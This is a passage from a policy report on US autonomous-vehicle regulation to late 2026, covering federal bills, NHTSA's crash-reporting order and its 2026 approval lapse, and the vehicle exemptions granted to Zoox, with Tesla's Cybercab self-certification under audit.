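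The bill then stalled. On May 21 the full committee sent the House a broader NHTSA bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which had gone through the same subcommittee session, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). The tracking site Congress Docket recorded the vote as 48 to 1 and still listed the SELF DRIVE Act at the subcommittee stage. Among other things, the broader bill would give NHTSA one year to decide each exemption request, a change that evidently divided members far less than preemption did.

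Provisions for self-driving trucks did better, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee included them in the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion highway bill. They began as the AMERICA DRIVES Act, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from Rep. Vince Fong's office. The committee approved the whole bill 62 to 2, according to its official record (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2026). Only the committee had approved the bill, so the title of the law firm Holland & Knight's account of the vote, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), is misleading.

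The bill would give the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the Department of Transportation's trucking regulator, two years to set safety requirements for driverless trucks. Manufacturers of Level 4 and 5 trucks would take on the legal duties of a driver, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*. Like the SELF DRIVE Act, the bill relies on a safety case prepared by the manufacturer. It would require companies to report incidents and to keep a person aboard school buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials. The regulator could override state laws it found stricter than the federal rules, so preemption would depend on an agency decision rather than a company's own document.

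The truck provisions would also settle a dispute over roadside warnings. Federal rules require someone to place warning devices around a broken-down truck, which is difficult if nobody is aboard. Reason (2026) called the requirement a de facto ban on driverless trucks. The bill would allow flashing beacons on the cab instead.

Members introduced two narrower bills over the summer. Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, introduced in late July, would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how automated vehicles interact with emergency crews. The Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act, which the American Trucking Associations endorsed in August, aims to keep vehicle safety rules consistent across the states (Guthrie, 2026, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*).

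### How well the usual explanations fit

Disagreement over preemption is the explanation that best fits the record of why Congress passed no statute. It helped stop the Senate bill in 2018 and split the House subcommittee along party lines in 2026. Yet in 2017 House Democrats had let through a ban on state rules that was broader on paper than the one they rejected in 2026. The most likely reason for the change is that driverless cars, mostly an experiment in 2017, were carrying paying passengers under state permits by 2026, so members could see which powers their states stood to lose.

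The dispute over the right to sue explains the failures of 2018 and 2020 well, but not the 2026 vote. Under the 2026 text, compliance does not exempt a company from common-law liability. The text does not limit arbitration, but the main objections reported from the subcommittee concerned state authority and safety data. Even in 2018, a concession on arbitration did not keep the trial lawyers' support.

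Labor opposition was strongest in 2021, and the 2026 truck bill suggests that it is open to bargaining. Driverless vehicles threaten union jobs most directly in trucking, yet all but one of the committee's Democrats voted for the highway bill. It offered grants for worker training and gave labor groups seats on the panel that would help write the rules. The 2021 amendment had offered workers nothing, according to the unions. Highway money surely won votes too, so the margin does not reliably measure support for driverless trucks.

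Committee jurisdiction decided which provisions could go in the same bill. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee oversees the trucking regulator, while Energy and Commerce oversees NHTSA. As Covington explains, the highway bill therefore gave NHTSA no similar instructions for cars. Congress has to renew the highway bill every few years, but provisions for cars needed a separate bill. Jurisdiction can't explain the whole decade, though, because Energy and Commerce got a car bill through the House in 2017.

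Agency action is the hardest explanation to test, because no lawmaker has an incentive to cite it. Companies could go ahead without a statute. Waymo and General Motors were already launching commercial services, or preparing to, when AV START failed. In January 2026 the trucking regulator gave the developer Aurora a temporary waiver from the roadside warning rules, opened it to other operators, and later extended it to July 9. It was also considering a five-year exemption. The waiver eased the problem that the truck bill was meant to solve. Meanwhile, NHTSA has been removing requirements for manual controls and granting exemptions.

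These steps reduced the harm to the industry when a bill failed, but a statute was still necessary. Only Congress can raise the exemption cap, and NHTSA cannot displace state permit systems by issuing guidance. Companies kept lobbying for a law, so agency action probably weakened the pressure to compromise but did not cause the disagreements.

The disputes over preemption and lawsuits both arise from the lack of a federal standard that tests self-driving systems, which leaves state rules and jury verdicts as the main ways to hold a company responsible for how its system drives. Under the 2017 and 2026 bills, states would give up some of that power in return for safety documents that NHTSA would not have to evaluate. By putting off a performance standard, NHTSA made a statute harder to pass, because opponents had no federal test to accept in place of state control.

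### December 2026 and the next Congress

The old highway law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. In July, Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee responsible for highways, was already seeking a short extension (Ogozalek 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). Congress extended the programs to December 11 (Obando 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*).

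The November midterms then gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027. Just after the election, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated the highway bill and was unlikely to do so with fewer than 20 working days left. Another short extension is therefore more likely than a driverless truck law this month. Any bill that has not become law will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

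The truck provisions have the better chance of returning. Rick Larsen, the Washington Democrat who is likely to chair the transportation committee, said in November that he would not start from scratch, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. Campaigners want him to abandon the bill, mostly because of its road spending, though safety groups also object that it would speed the rollout of untested automated vehicles. As many as a third of the committee's seats could change hands, so the 62 votes in May are only a rough guide to 2027.

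The car bill will need larger changes. It passed its subcommittee with no Democratic votes, and Democrats will set that committee's agenda from January. If Pallone returns as chairman, the next draft will need his support. He opposed forced arbitration in 2020, and his party voted against the preemption terms in 2026. A compromise might let states keep their permits until NHTSA had reviewed a company's safety case or adopted a driving test. It would still need Republican support in the Senate, where most bills require 60 votes, and President Trump's signature.

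## 2021 to 2026: the standing order that made crash reporting compulsory

While Congress argued over what self-driving companies should disclose, NHTSA ordered them to report crashes. It served Standing General Order 2021-01 on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Five years later the order was still in force, but NHTSA had narrowed it and had apparently let the approval needed to enforce it expire.

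Before the order, NHTSA learned of automation crashes from news reports, the police and voluntary reports from companies, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Some manufacturers also filed quarterly early warning reports, but only on a limited set of deaths and injuries that someone had blamed on a defect. Those reports did not identify which vehicles had an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 driver assistance, and companies that only operated robotaxi fleets did not have to file them.

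### A reporting duty without a rulemaking

NHTSA issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) under its power to demand reports "by general or special order", so it did not have to publish a proposal, answer comments or first find a defect.

The main procedural hurdle was getting clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Clearance normally follows public comment periods of 60 and then 30 days. On June 29, NHTSA asked for emergency approval within one business day. NHTSA argued in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) that recent crashes had killed and seriously injured people and that the normal timetable was reasonably likely to cause public harm. OMB granted six months' approval the next day, according to a later notice from NHTSA (2021). In March 2023, OMB approved the collection for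 three more years.

NHTSA took about two days to impose a reporting duty on most of the industry. Its attempts to write a performance standard began in 2018 and have not yet produced one. But the order only requires companies to report information, so a company whose cars drive badly can still comply fully.

### Who must report, and when

The companies NHTSA has named include carmakers, truck makers, robotaxi developers, parts suppliers and the chipmakers Nvidia and Qualcomm. The 2021 list also included Apple and Verizon. Individual car owners, dealers and government bodies do not have to report.

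NHTSA has to keep the list current, because a company that is not on it does not have to report crashes, however many cars it runs. In 2023 the list included Yandex Self Driving Group, at an address in Newburyport, Massachusetts. By 2025 it listed Avride, a robotaxi developer, at that address. Some people named on the list have also moved between industry and government. Peter Simshauser, who signed the 2025 version as NHTSA's Chief Counsel, was on the two previous lists as general counsel of the developer Motional. James Owens, who once led NHTSA, is on the 2025 list as chief legal and policy officer of the delivery-robot company Nuro.

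A crash is reportable only if it happened on a public road and the automation was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. The 30 seconds matter because a system can hand control back to a human just before impact. NHTSA also defined "crash" broadly, so a vehicle that swerves and causes two other cars to collide is involved in the crash even if it touches neither.

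The deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, which can come from its own sensors, a customer, a lawsuit or a news story. An allegation counts as notice, so the company cannot wait until it has checked the facts, and early reports often contain gaps and errors.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties, and NHTSA can ask the Justice Department to sue to obtain the missing answers. The maximum penalty was $22,992 per violation per day in NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) and had risen by about a fifth by 2025. NHTSA has penalized the robotaxi company Cruise over its reporting.

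### Three amendments

The first amendment, in August 2021, moved the reports from a PDF form to a website but did not change the crash criteria. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) allowed more time to report crashes that set off an air bag or left a vehicle needing a tow but did not send anyone to the hospital.

The third amendment, in April 2025, went much further than the first two. NHTSA kept the order's basic structure but reduced what companies had to file. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports speculation early in the second Trump administration that the agency would repeal the order.

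The table uses NHTSA's term "vulnerable road user" for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and anyone else who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels.

| | Original, June 2021 | First amendment, August 2021 | Second amendment, April 2023 | Third amendment, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | June 29, 2021 | August 12, 2021 | May 15, 2023 | June 16, 2025 |
| Death or trip to a hospital | 1 day, then an update on day 10 | Same | Same | 5 days |
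| Vulnerable road user | 1 day if involved in any way | Same | Same | 5 days, only if struck |
| Air bag opens, no injury | 1 day | Same | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed, no injury | 1 day | Same | 5 days | 5 days for an ADS, no report for Level 2 |
| Other ADS crashes | All, monthly | Same | Same | Some property damage, monthly |
| Month without news | Report required | Same | Same | No report |
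| Several companies, one crash | Each reports | Same | Same | Usually one reports |
| Runs until | June 29, 2024 | Same | April 5, 2026 | April 24, 2028 |

For the last group of ADS crashes, the 2025 version requires a report if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that figure, a company reports only if its vehicle was the only one in the crash or if it struck another vehicle or an object.

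NHTSA gave two main reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. The first was that companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The second was that most companies contacted NHTSA directly after a serious crash. But relying on that contact makes the agency depend on a company's goodwill in the cases where the company has most to hide.

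### One crash under the 2023 and 2025 versions

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a driverless taxi on a Friday evening. The taxi brakes and misses the cyclist, but a van hits the taxi from behind. Nobody is hurt, no air bag deploys, and both vehicles drive away with $800 of damage between them. One company on NHTSA's list developed the driving system and another built the car. Both companies learn of the crash that evening.

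Under the 2023 version, the crash counts as involving a vulnerable road user because the cyclist allegedly contributed to it by influencing how the taxi drove. The developer must report by Saturday and send an update on the tenth day, a Monday. The carmaker must do the same, even though NHTSA already has the developer's report. If either company receives important new information later, it must file again the following month.

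Under the 2025 version, neither company has to report anything, because no vehicle struck the cyclist, the taxi did not strike the van, and the damage is below $1,000.

Small changes to the facts would make the crash reportable again. If it caused $3,000 of damage, one of the companies would have to report it by the fifteenth of the next month. If an ambulance took the van's driver to a hospital, the deadline would be five days. If the taxi had hit the van instead, even a scratch would require a monthly report. But if the taxi were an ordinary car using Level 2 assistance, its maker would not have to report the crash even if it caused $3,000 of damage or a vehicle had to be towed.

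NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that it wanted to filter out many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary one. But as worded, the order also excludes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a moving or braking robotaxi. A series of small rear-end collisions could be the first sign that software brakes too sharply.

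NHTSA accepted that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is standing still. It replied that companies must still report the more severe cases and that, after reviewing thousands of reports, it had found "fender bender" incidents less likely to be useful. That experience supports its position, but a fault that causes only minor damage today could cause injuries at a higher speed, and outside researchers can no longer look for it in these reports.

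### What the changes saved

NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the current reports, about 39 percent less than the 31,319 under the previous approval. The categories that the agency abolished account for 5,639 of the 12,111 hours saved. The rest comes from revising the estimates for the remaining categories to reflect the narrower criteria and the companies' greater experience.

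| Type of report | Reports a year | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, five-day | 3,704 | 7,396 |
| Level 2, updates | 333 | 688 |
| ADS, five-day | 2,810 | 5,628 |
| ADS, updates | 112 | 268 |
| ADS, monthly | 2,615 | 5,226 |
| New accounts | none | 2 |
| Total | 9,574 | 19,208 |

These figures are forecasts that assume two hours of work per report, split among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. NHTSA's first forecast, in June 2021, was 12,539 hours, less than it later forecast for even the streamlined order.

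The sums are small for an industry of this size. NHTSA estimates that the current order takes about $2.4 million a year in labor, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects the order to cover on average. At the same hourly rate, the reduction in hours saves the industry about $1.5 million a year. The agency had good reason to abolish duplicate reports, which it said sometimes caused confusion, and monthly forms confirming that a company had nothing to report. The savings are a weaker reason to give up information about actual crashes.

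### From a report to a recall

A crash report has no legal consequence by itself. A NHTSA analyst first decides whether the incident needs further review, and the agency expects this decision to take 15 minutes for three-quarters of the reports. NHTSA can then question the company, compare the crash with similar ones and open a formal defect investigation, which may end in a recall.

NHTSA refused a request to drop Level 2 systems from the order because, it said, the reports on them had informed "numerous" investigations. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, so without the reports the agency would depend largely on complaints, police and journalists to learn that the automation was on in a crash.

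Driverless fleets have also faced investigations and recalls. NHTSA began investigating Avride in May 2026, and Waymo has recalled thousands of cars over their driving in construction zones. The order cannot be credited with every such case, because NHTSA also learns of defects from consumer complaints, media reports and the manufacturers themselves.

Waymo's recall shows that the order can miss serious driving errors. Under the order, a "crash" requires a physical impact, so a company does not have to report a robotaxi that speeds through a closed work zone without hitting anything, or one that passes a stopped school bus while children are getting off. Commenters asked NHTSA in 2026 to add near misses, but the agency refused because of the extra work for companies.

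The order therefore gives NHTSA its most consistent evidence after a crash. It helps much less when a car behaves dangerously but luck or another driver prevents a crash. The agency can investigate those incidents too, but it has to learn about them in some other way.

### Weaknesses in the data

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, and journalists and researchers use them to compare companies. The agency's web page on the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns against simple comparisons. NHTSA defended the design again in spring 2026, when it received 14 comments on renewing OMB's approval. Four came from one person, and others came from the Texas and Virginia transportation departments, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Consumer Reports and the carmakers' trade group, Auto Innovators. No robotaxi company filed under its own name. Most commenters supported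 renewal but wanted changes, and NHTSA made none.

#### No mileage

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. A company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has a much better record than one with 20 crashes in a million miles, yet it looks worse in NHTSA's file. Researchers must get mileage from other sources to calculate a crash rate.

NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning tool for defects and was never meant to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. The agency can ask for mileage once it investigates. That is a fair description of the order's purpose, but mileage would also help NHTSA spot defects. Ten similar crashes in a month suggest a defect more strongly if the fleet has stayed the same size than if it has tripled. Fleet operators presumably know their mileage already, so reporting it should add little work for them. The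 SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would have made ADS companies report mileage every quarter.

#### Uneven detection

A robotaxi typically has many sensors and can quickly send its operator a detailed record of a crash. But the maker of a privately owned Level 2 car may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on. NHTSA acknowledges that its data is missing some reportable crashes for this reason.

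A manufacturer with good data connections can therefore look more dangerous than one whose cars record little. The order does not correct this, because it requires companies to report new information they receive but not to look for it. Companies have some reason to avoid learning too much about crashes, although they also need crash data to improve their products and defend against lawsuits.

#### Redactions

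A company may claim that three parts of a report are confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. If the company files the claim properly, NHTSA keeps the material secret until its Chief Counsel rules on the claim. The public may then learn that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian in a certain city and month, but not what the robotaxi was doing.

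Consumer Reports supported renewal in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* but objected that companies could conceal critical details. It cited its January 2026 survey, in which 89 percent of Americans said self-driving companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

NHTSA answered that federal law forbids it to release confidential business information, even to state governments, and that the order already limits confidentiality claims to three fields. It promised to keep reviewing whether it could publish more. The restriction matters because states decide whether many of these fleets may operate. Officials in Texas or Virginia see the same redacted file as everyone else unless their state requires its own reports. NHTSA wants to avoid that duplication, since one aim of its current policy is to replace what it calls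 an "onerous patchwork" of state laws.

#### Misclassified and unverified reports

Under earlier versions of the order, some companies reported Level 2 systems as ADS, and others reported ADS as Level 2. NHTSA now sorts its charts by the type of system engaged, and said in 2025 that it was working with companies to correct the records. A company that wrongly treats its system as Level 2 will also apply the looser reporting criteria.

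Two commenters wanted some form of independent verification. NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports, which are useful because they arrive while the evidence is fresh, and that it already checks them against police reports, news stories and complaints. Those checks work best for serious crashes that attract attention and are less likely to expose a company that leaves out minor ones.

The 2025 changes also made trends harder to measure. Companies no longer report every ADS crash, so a fall in the count after June 2025 may reflect the narrower criteria instead of better driving.

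### The 2026 renewal

The order and OMB's approval of it expire separately. NHTSA sets the order's term, and its last two amendments each restarted that term. The 2023 version would have ended in April 2026, a date that still appears in some accounts, but the 2025 version replaced it and runs until April 24, 2028. OMB's approval dated from March 6, 2023 and lasted three years, so it needed renewal in 2026.

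NHTSA started the extension process late. It published *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) on March 4, two days before the third anniversary of the approval. The notice requested an "extension of a currently approved" collection and opened a 60-day comment period, so NHTSA could not have finished the normal process in time even if OMB had let the approval run to the end of March.

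On May 26 the agency published its second notice, opening another 30 days of comment. This time it requested a "reinstatement of a previously approved" collection and described the reports as arriving under its "previous approval". OMB calls a request an extension if the approval is still in force and a reinstatement if it has expired or been discontinued.

The approval therefore almost certainly lapsed in March 2026. The main evidence against this is that NHTSA still described the collection as "currently approved" in a supporting statement from late May. But NHTSA calls the request a reinstatement in the same document, so the phrase is probably left over from an earlier draft. Comments were open until late June, so the gap probably lasted at least about three months. The notices predate OMB's decision, so they can't show whether or when the approval resumed.

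#### What a lapse does to penalties

During a lapse, a company generally has a defense against penalties for not reporting. The Department of Labor summarized the rule in an unrelated notice, saying that people generally can't be penalized for ignoring an information collection that lacks a valid OMB control number (DOL 2025). NHTSA acknowledged the same principle in its May notice, writing that a person "is not required to respond" without a valid number.

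The protection would have covered the order's reports, for which OMB's approval had expired. But the Paperwork Reduction Act exempts investigations of specific companies, so NHTSA could still question a manufacturer it was investigating. It could hardly use that exemption for the order itself, because the order covers a whole industry and the agency has sought OMB's approval for it since 2021. Manufacturers also kept their separate duty to report safety defects, and they could presumably still be punished for failing to report before the lapse.

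Such lapses are common. OMB's *Appendix D FY 2023 PRA Violations* (2024) reports 334 violations of the Act across the government in one year, 290 of them involving expired approvals. A missed deadline is therefore a more likely explanation than a quiet attempt to end the order, especially since NHTSA was asking for three more years. The lapse may also have had little practical effect. Companies already had reporting systems, and a robotaxi operator that stopped reporting would have risked damaging its relationship with the agency that decides on exemptions and recalls.

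Still, the lapse showed that the order could be weakened without a repeal, a successful lawsuit or action by Congress. NHTSA began its paperwork too late, and that alone put the main legal threat behind the reporting duty in doubt for months.

#### The promised permanent rule

NHTSA has planned for some time to turn the order into a regulation. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, which describes the order as it stood before the 2025 amendment, reported that the agency would publish a proposal that November, but the agency missed that date. On May 26, 2026, NHTSA was still "planning a rulemaking" and discussed what would happen "if a proposed rule is published". It cited the plan as a reason to put off some changes, telling commenters that they might be able to comment on the order's scope during the rulemaking.

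A regulation would have no three-year term, and a later administration would need another rulemaking to repeal it. It could also apply to every company of a certain kind, so NHTSA would not have to serve each new company with an order. But it would not prevent another lapse like the one in 2026, because reporting duties in regulations also need OMB's approval.

Without a rule, NHTSA will have to reissue the order by April 24, 2028 to keep it in force. That date falls within President Trump's term, so the administration that narrowed the order in 2025 will also decide whether to renew it. If OMB grants the three-year approval that NHTSA requested, the approval will outlast the order.

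## 2020 to 2026: exemptions that became a form of licence

A driverless car needs no federal permission as long as it keeps its steering wheel and pedals. If the maker removes them, the car no longer complies with federal safety standards, even if its software is unchanged, and the company needs an exemption from NHTSA to sell it or run it as a taxi. The agency has no general power to license driverless cars, but by July 2026 it was using the terms of an exemption to restrict the weather a robotaxi could drive in and the age at which a child could ride alone.

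Most of the conflict concerns equipment that a computer does not use. The brake standard requires a foot control, and other standards require mirrors, windshield wipers and a display that shows the driver which gear is engaged. Waymo has avoided the problem by installing its system in cars that still have manual controls. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a car without them, so it needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not need, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

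Whether a company needs federal permission therefore depends on what is inside the cabin, not on how well the car drives. A company with weak software can start carrying passengers as soon as a state allows it if its cars have steering wheels, while one with better software may wait years because its cars don't.

### The cap and a fleet of 10,000

Developers of automated driving systems (ADS) have typically sought Part 555 exemptions on the grounds of a new safety feature, a low-emission vehicle or equal overall safety, according to NHTSA. An exemption on any of these grounds is limited to two years and 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months. The statute counts vehicles "sold", which leaves out robotaxis that a company makes and keeps. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* closes that gap by also counting vehicles that a company makes for commercial use on public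 roads.

The two-year limit applies to production. Cars built under the exemption can stay on the road afterwards, but the terms of the grant apply for the life of each car. A company that files a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption expires can keep building cars under it until NHTSA decides on the application.

A company that wants 10,000 robotaxis without manual controls needs four annual quotas of 2,500. One exemption covers only two years and 5,000 cars, so the company must win at least one renewal. If it built its full quota at the start of each exemption year, it would finish the last 2,500 just after the third anniversary of the grant. For an exemption that began in July 2026, as Zoox's did, that means the summer of 2029 at the earliest.

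The cap also limits how large a fleet can become, because replacement cars count toward it. The largest fleet a company can sustain is 2,500 multiplied by the number of years each car stays in service. If its taxis last three years, it can keep at most 7,500 running. It needs each car to last four years to keep 10,000 running. A rival whose cars have steering wheels could add 10,000 in one year. Congress has considered bills to raise the cap since 2017 but has passed none.

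Zoox has probably not been close to the limit. EVMagz reported that Zoox recalled 270 vehicles in May 2025 to fix their software after a crash in Las Vegas, which suggests a fleet far smaller than one year's quota.

### Exemptions for tests and demonstrations

NHTSA's Automated Vehicle Exemption Program is based on a separate section of the Safety Act for research and demonstrations, which does not cap the number of vehicles. NHTSA questions the applicant and decides by letter, without the public comment period that Part 555 requires. But the company cannot charge for rides, as Covington explains, so the program can support a trial but not a taxi business.

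Most of those trials have been small. From 2016 through 2025, NHTSA exempted more than 460 imported vehicles for over 360 projects in 31 states. Until April 2025 the agency accepted only imports, because its regulations for this section dealt only with them. A company that built its prototypes abroad therefore had a quick route to American roads that a company that built them in the United States lacked. NHTSA opened the program to domestic vehicles through an open letter from its Chief Counsel and is now preparing a rule that does the same.

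### Nuro and General Motors

Nuro, a delivery company, received the first Part 555 exemption for a vehicle with an ADS in February 2020, about 16 months after it applied. Its R2 was an easy case because it carried groceries and other goods, had no seats, and could not exceed 25 miles per hour. NHTSA excused it from requirements for mirrors, a windshield and the behavior of the backup camera display, and allowed up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. In return, Nuro had to report on how the vehicles performed and consult the communities where it used them.

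In February 2022, General Motors applied for an exemption for the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that its subsidiary Cruise planned to run as a robotaxi. NHTSA took public comments that summer but never reached a decision. GM stopped work on the Origin in July 2024 and later withdrew the application. Ford had also withdrawn an exemption application after a long delay, according to EVMagz.

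The delay was only part of the reason the Origin failed. Cruise had lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM was already cutting its spending on robotaxis. Still, when GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, announced that Cruise would switch to a new version of the Chevrolet Bolt, which has a steering wheel, she told shareholders that the change would remove the regulatory uncertainty caused by the Origin's unusual design.

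NHTSA (2025) later blamed such delays on having to ask applicants for a lot of extra information and on trying to write one set of terms for a vehicle's whole life while its software kept changing.

### Zoox, from self-certification to exemption

Zoox first tried to avoid the exemption process. In July 2022 it certified that its robotaxi, a small carriage without manual controls, met every federal standard. It had few good alternatives, because GM's exemption application was still pending and the demonstration program did not accept American-built vehicles.

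NHTSA opened an investigation and ordered Zoox to explain its certification. Zoox defended its position and stressed that it would own and run the whole fleet, so it could fix any problem quickly. That was a fair point about risk, but it didn't address whether the car met requirements such as having a foot brake. In December 2024 NHTSA issued an inspection report that listed several apparent violations of the standards, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025).

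The two sides settled in August 2025. NHTSA (2025) closed the investigation and gave Zoox a demonstration exemption, the first for American-built vehicles, and Zoox agreed to remove its claims of compliance. The exemption covered only the existing fleet, as InsideEVs reported, and did not allow Zoox to charge fares. It also left open whether a company could ever certify such a car under the existing standards.

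Zoox then applied for a commercial exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025) announced the application on September 25, but the agency did not ask for comments until March 2026, after Zoox had answered questions and supplied more documents. The docket received 120 comments. Covington lists Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several disability groups among the supporters and organized labor among the critics.

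NHTSA announced the exemption on July 30, about ten months after it published the application. In the grant, NHTSA (2026) found that the car was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. InsideEVs noted that Zoox still needed two California permits before it could charge for rides there.

NHTSA based its safety finding mainly on the vehicle's equipment. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the car's systems exceeded what the standards would require of an ordinary vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately" (Carrier Management, 2026). NHTSA used the terms of the exemption to address how the driving system would operate.

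### How Operational Authorizations work

The exemption, published in the Federal Register, includes a permanent condition that places Zoox's vehicles under continuing NHTSA oversight. The detailed rules are in a separate document called an Operational Authorization. NHTSA issued the first one at the same time and can replace it without reopening the exemption.

Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* summarizes the main terms. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times. Its cars may not operate in adverse weather or carry a child under eight without a companion. The company must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, and send it video, crash data and police reports after incidents. Carrier Management adds that the remote assistants must be in the United States, and that Zoox must publish maps of where it operates and may not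 sell the vehicles to the public.

If Zoox wants to serve a new city, it asks NHTSA for a modified authorization, and the agency can use the company's monthly reports to judge whether the cars are ready. If NHTSA agrees, it issues the new terms and places them in the public docket. NHTSA can also narrow or suspend the authorization at its discretion, and Zoox must be able to stop every car if the agency orders a halt because of an imminent danger.

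NHTSA must meet a stricter test to end the exemption altogether. It must find that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the Safety Act, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information, and it must publish a notice. Anyone may petition for this. The interim guidance, however, describes no public comment on changes to an authorization. Under the guidance, NHTSA will discuss conditions with the applicant beforehand and aim for terms that do not "unduly" burden it. People who live in a city that Zoox wants to enter may therefore learn the terms only after NHTSA and Zoox have agreed on them.

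The monthly reports improve safety oversight because they cover more than the crashes reported under NHTSA's standing order. Zoox must also report lane departures, traffic citations, system disengagements and inappropriate stops on the road, according to Carrier Management. For this one company, NHTSA will have the near-miss information that commenters asked it to collect from the whole industry.

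### Tesla's Cybercab

On September 3, 2026, Tesla launched a commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seat car without the usual steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla put dozens of them on the streets. Instead of seeking an exemption, Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the cars as compliant with all applicable standards. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) describes this as essentially the argument Zoox made in 2022 and later abandoned.

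NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. The central question it raises is how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab.

A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 requests, to be answered under oath. It asked, among other things, how the car satisfies the rule that a foot control must activate the brakes, and whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. Temporary controls could create a separate problem, because companies may not disable safety equipment that a standard requires. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until October 30, and then marked its whole answer confidential, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

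Tesla's legal position on the brake standard looks weak. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that a car without pedals could not meet the foot-control rule, however "driver" was interpreted. In June 2026 the agency proposed to remove the rule for such cars, which it would hardly need to do if the rule did not already apply to them. Tesla could reply that NHTSA described some of the proposed changes as clarifications. Tesla might also cite the agency's 2020 statement that manufacturers need not design vehicles to suit its test procedures, although the foot-control requirement is separate from those procedures.

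Even a weak argument that a vehicle meets the standards may be enough if the audit is slow. NHTSA issued its inspection report on Zoox about 29 months after the company's certification. At that pace, a report on the Cybercab would appear in early 2029, and the agency may have rewritten the standards by then. Zoox carried passengers for free from 2025 until it received its exemption.

NHTSA's handling of Zoox and Tesla is the clearest case of unequal treatment in the record, though Tesla's decision to self-certify created the difference more than any favor from the agency. *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Zoox's petition and approval with Tesla's self-certification and investigation. NHTSA opened an inquiry after each company self-certified. Zoox now has an exemption that sets a production cap, monthly reports and weather limits, while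 Tesla is under no such exemption conditions as its inquiry continues. If NHTSA lets this situation last, the next company will have good reason to self-certify before negotiating with the agency.

### AV STEP, the program that pleased nobody

The Biden administration had planned a more general system. Under AV STEP, which NHTSA (2024) released in December and proposed in January 2025, a company could have volunteered its ADS fleet for federal review. The company would have described how and where its vehicles operated, submitted to an independent assessment of its safety practices, and reported data to NHTSA while it took part. The proposal had separate steps for fleets that did and did not rely on a human to take over, and a route to exemptions for vehicles that did not meet the standards.

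NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. Industry comments suggested that few companies would join, and safety advocates doubted that a voluntary program would be comprehensive enough. Both objections arose because joining was optional. A company with ordinary cars could already operate without NHTSA's approval, so it had little reason to accept more scrutiny, and the companies that most needed scrutiny could stay out.

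The voluntary safety self-assessments had the same weakness, and AV STEP would have required much more work. It could have attracted companies that needed an exemption, since they had something to gain. Zoox is one such company, and its authorization now involves a similar combination of review, conditions and continuing reports. NHTSA gave up a program with common rules for all participants but kept much of its method for individual cases.

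### Exemptions for cars already built

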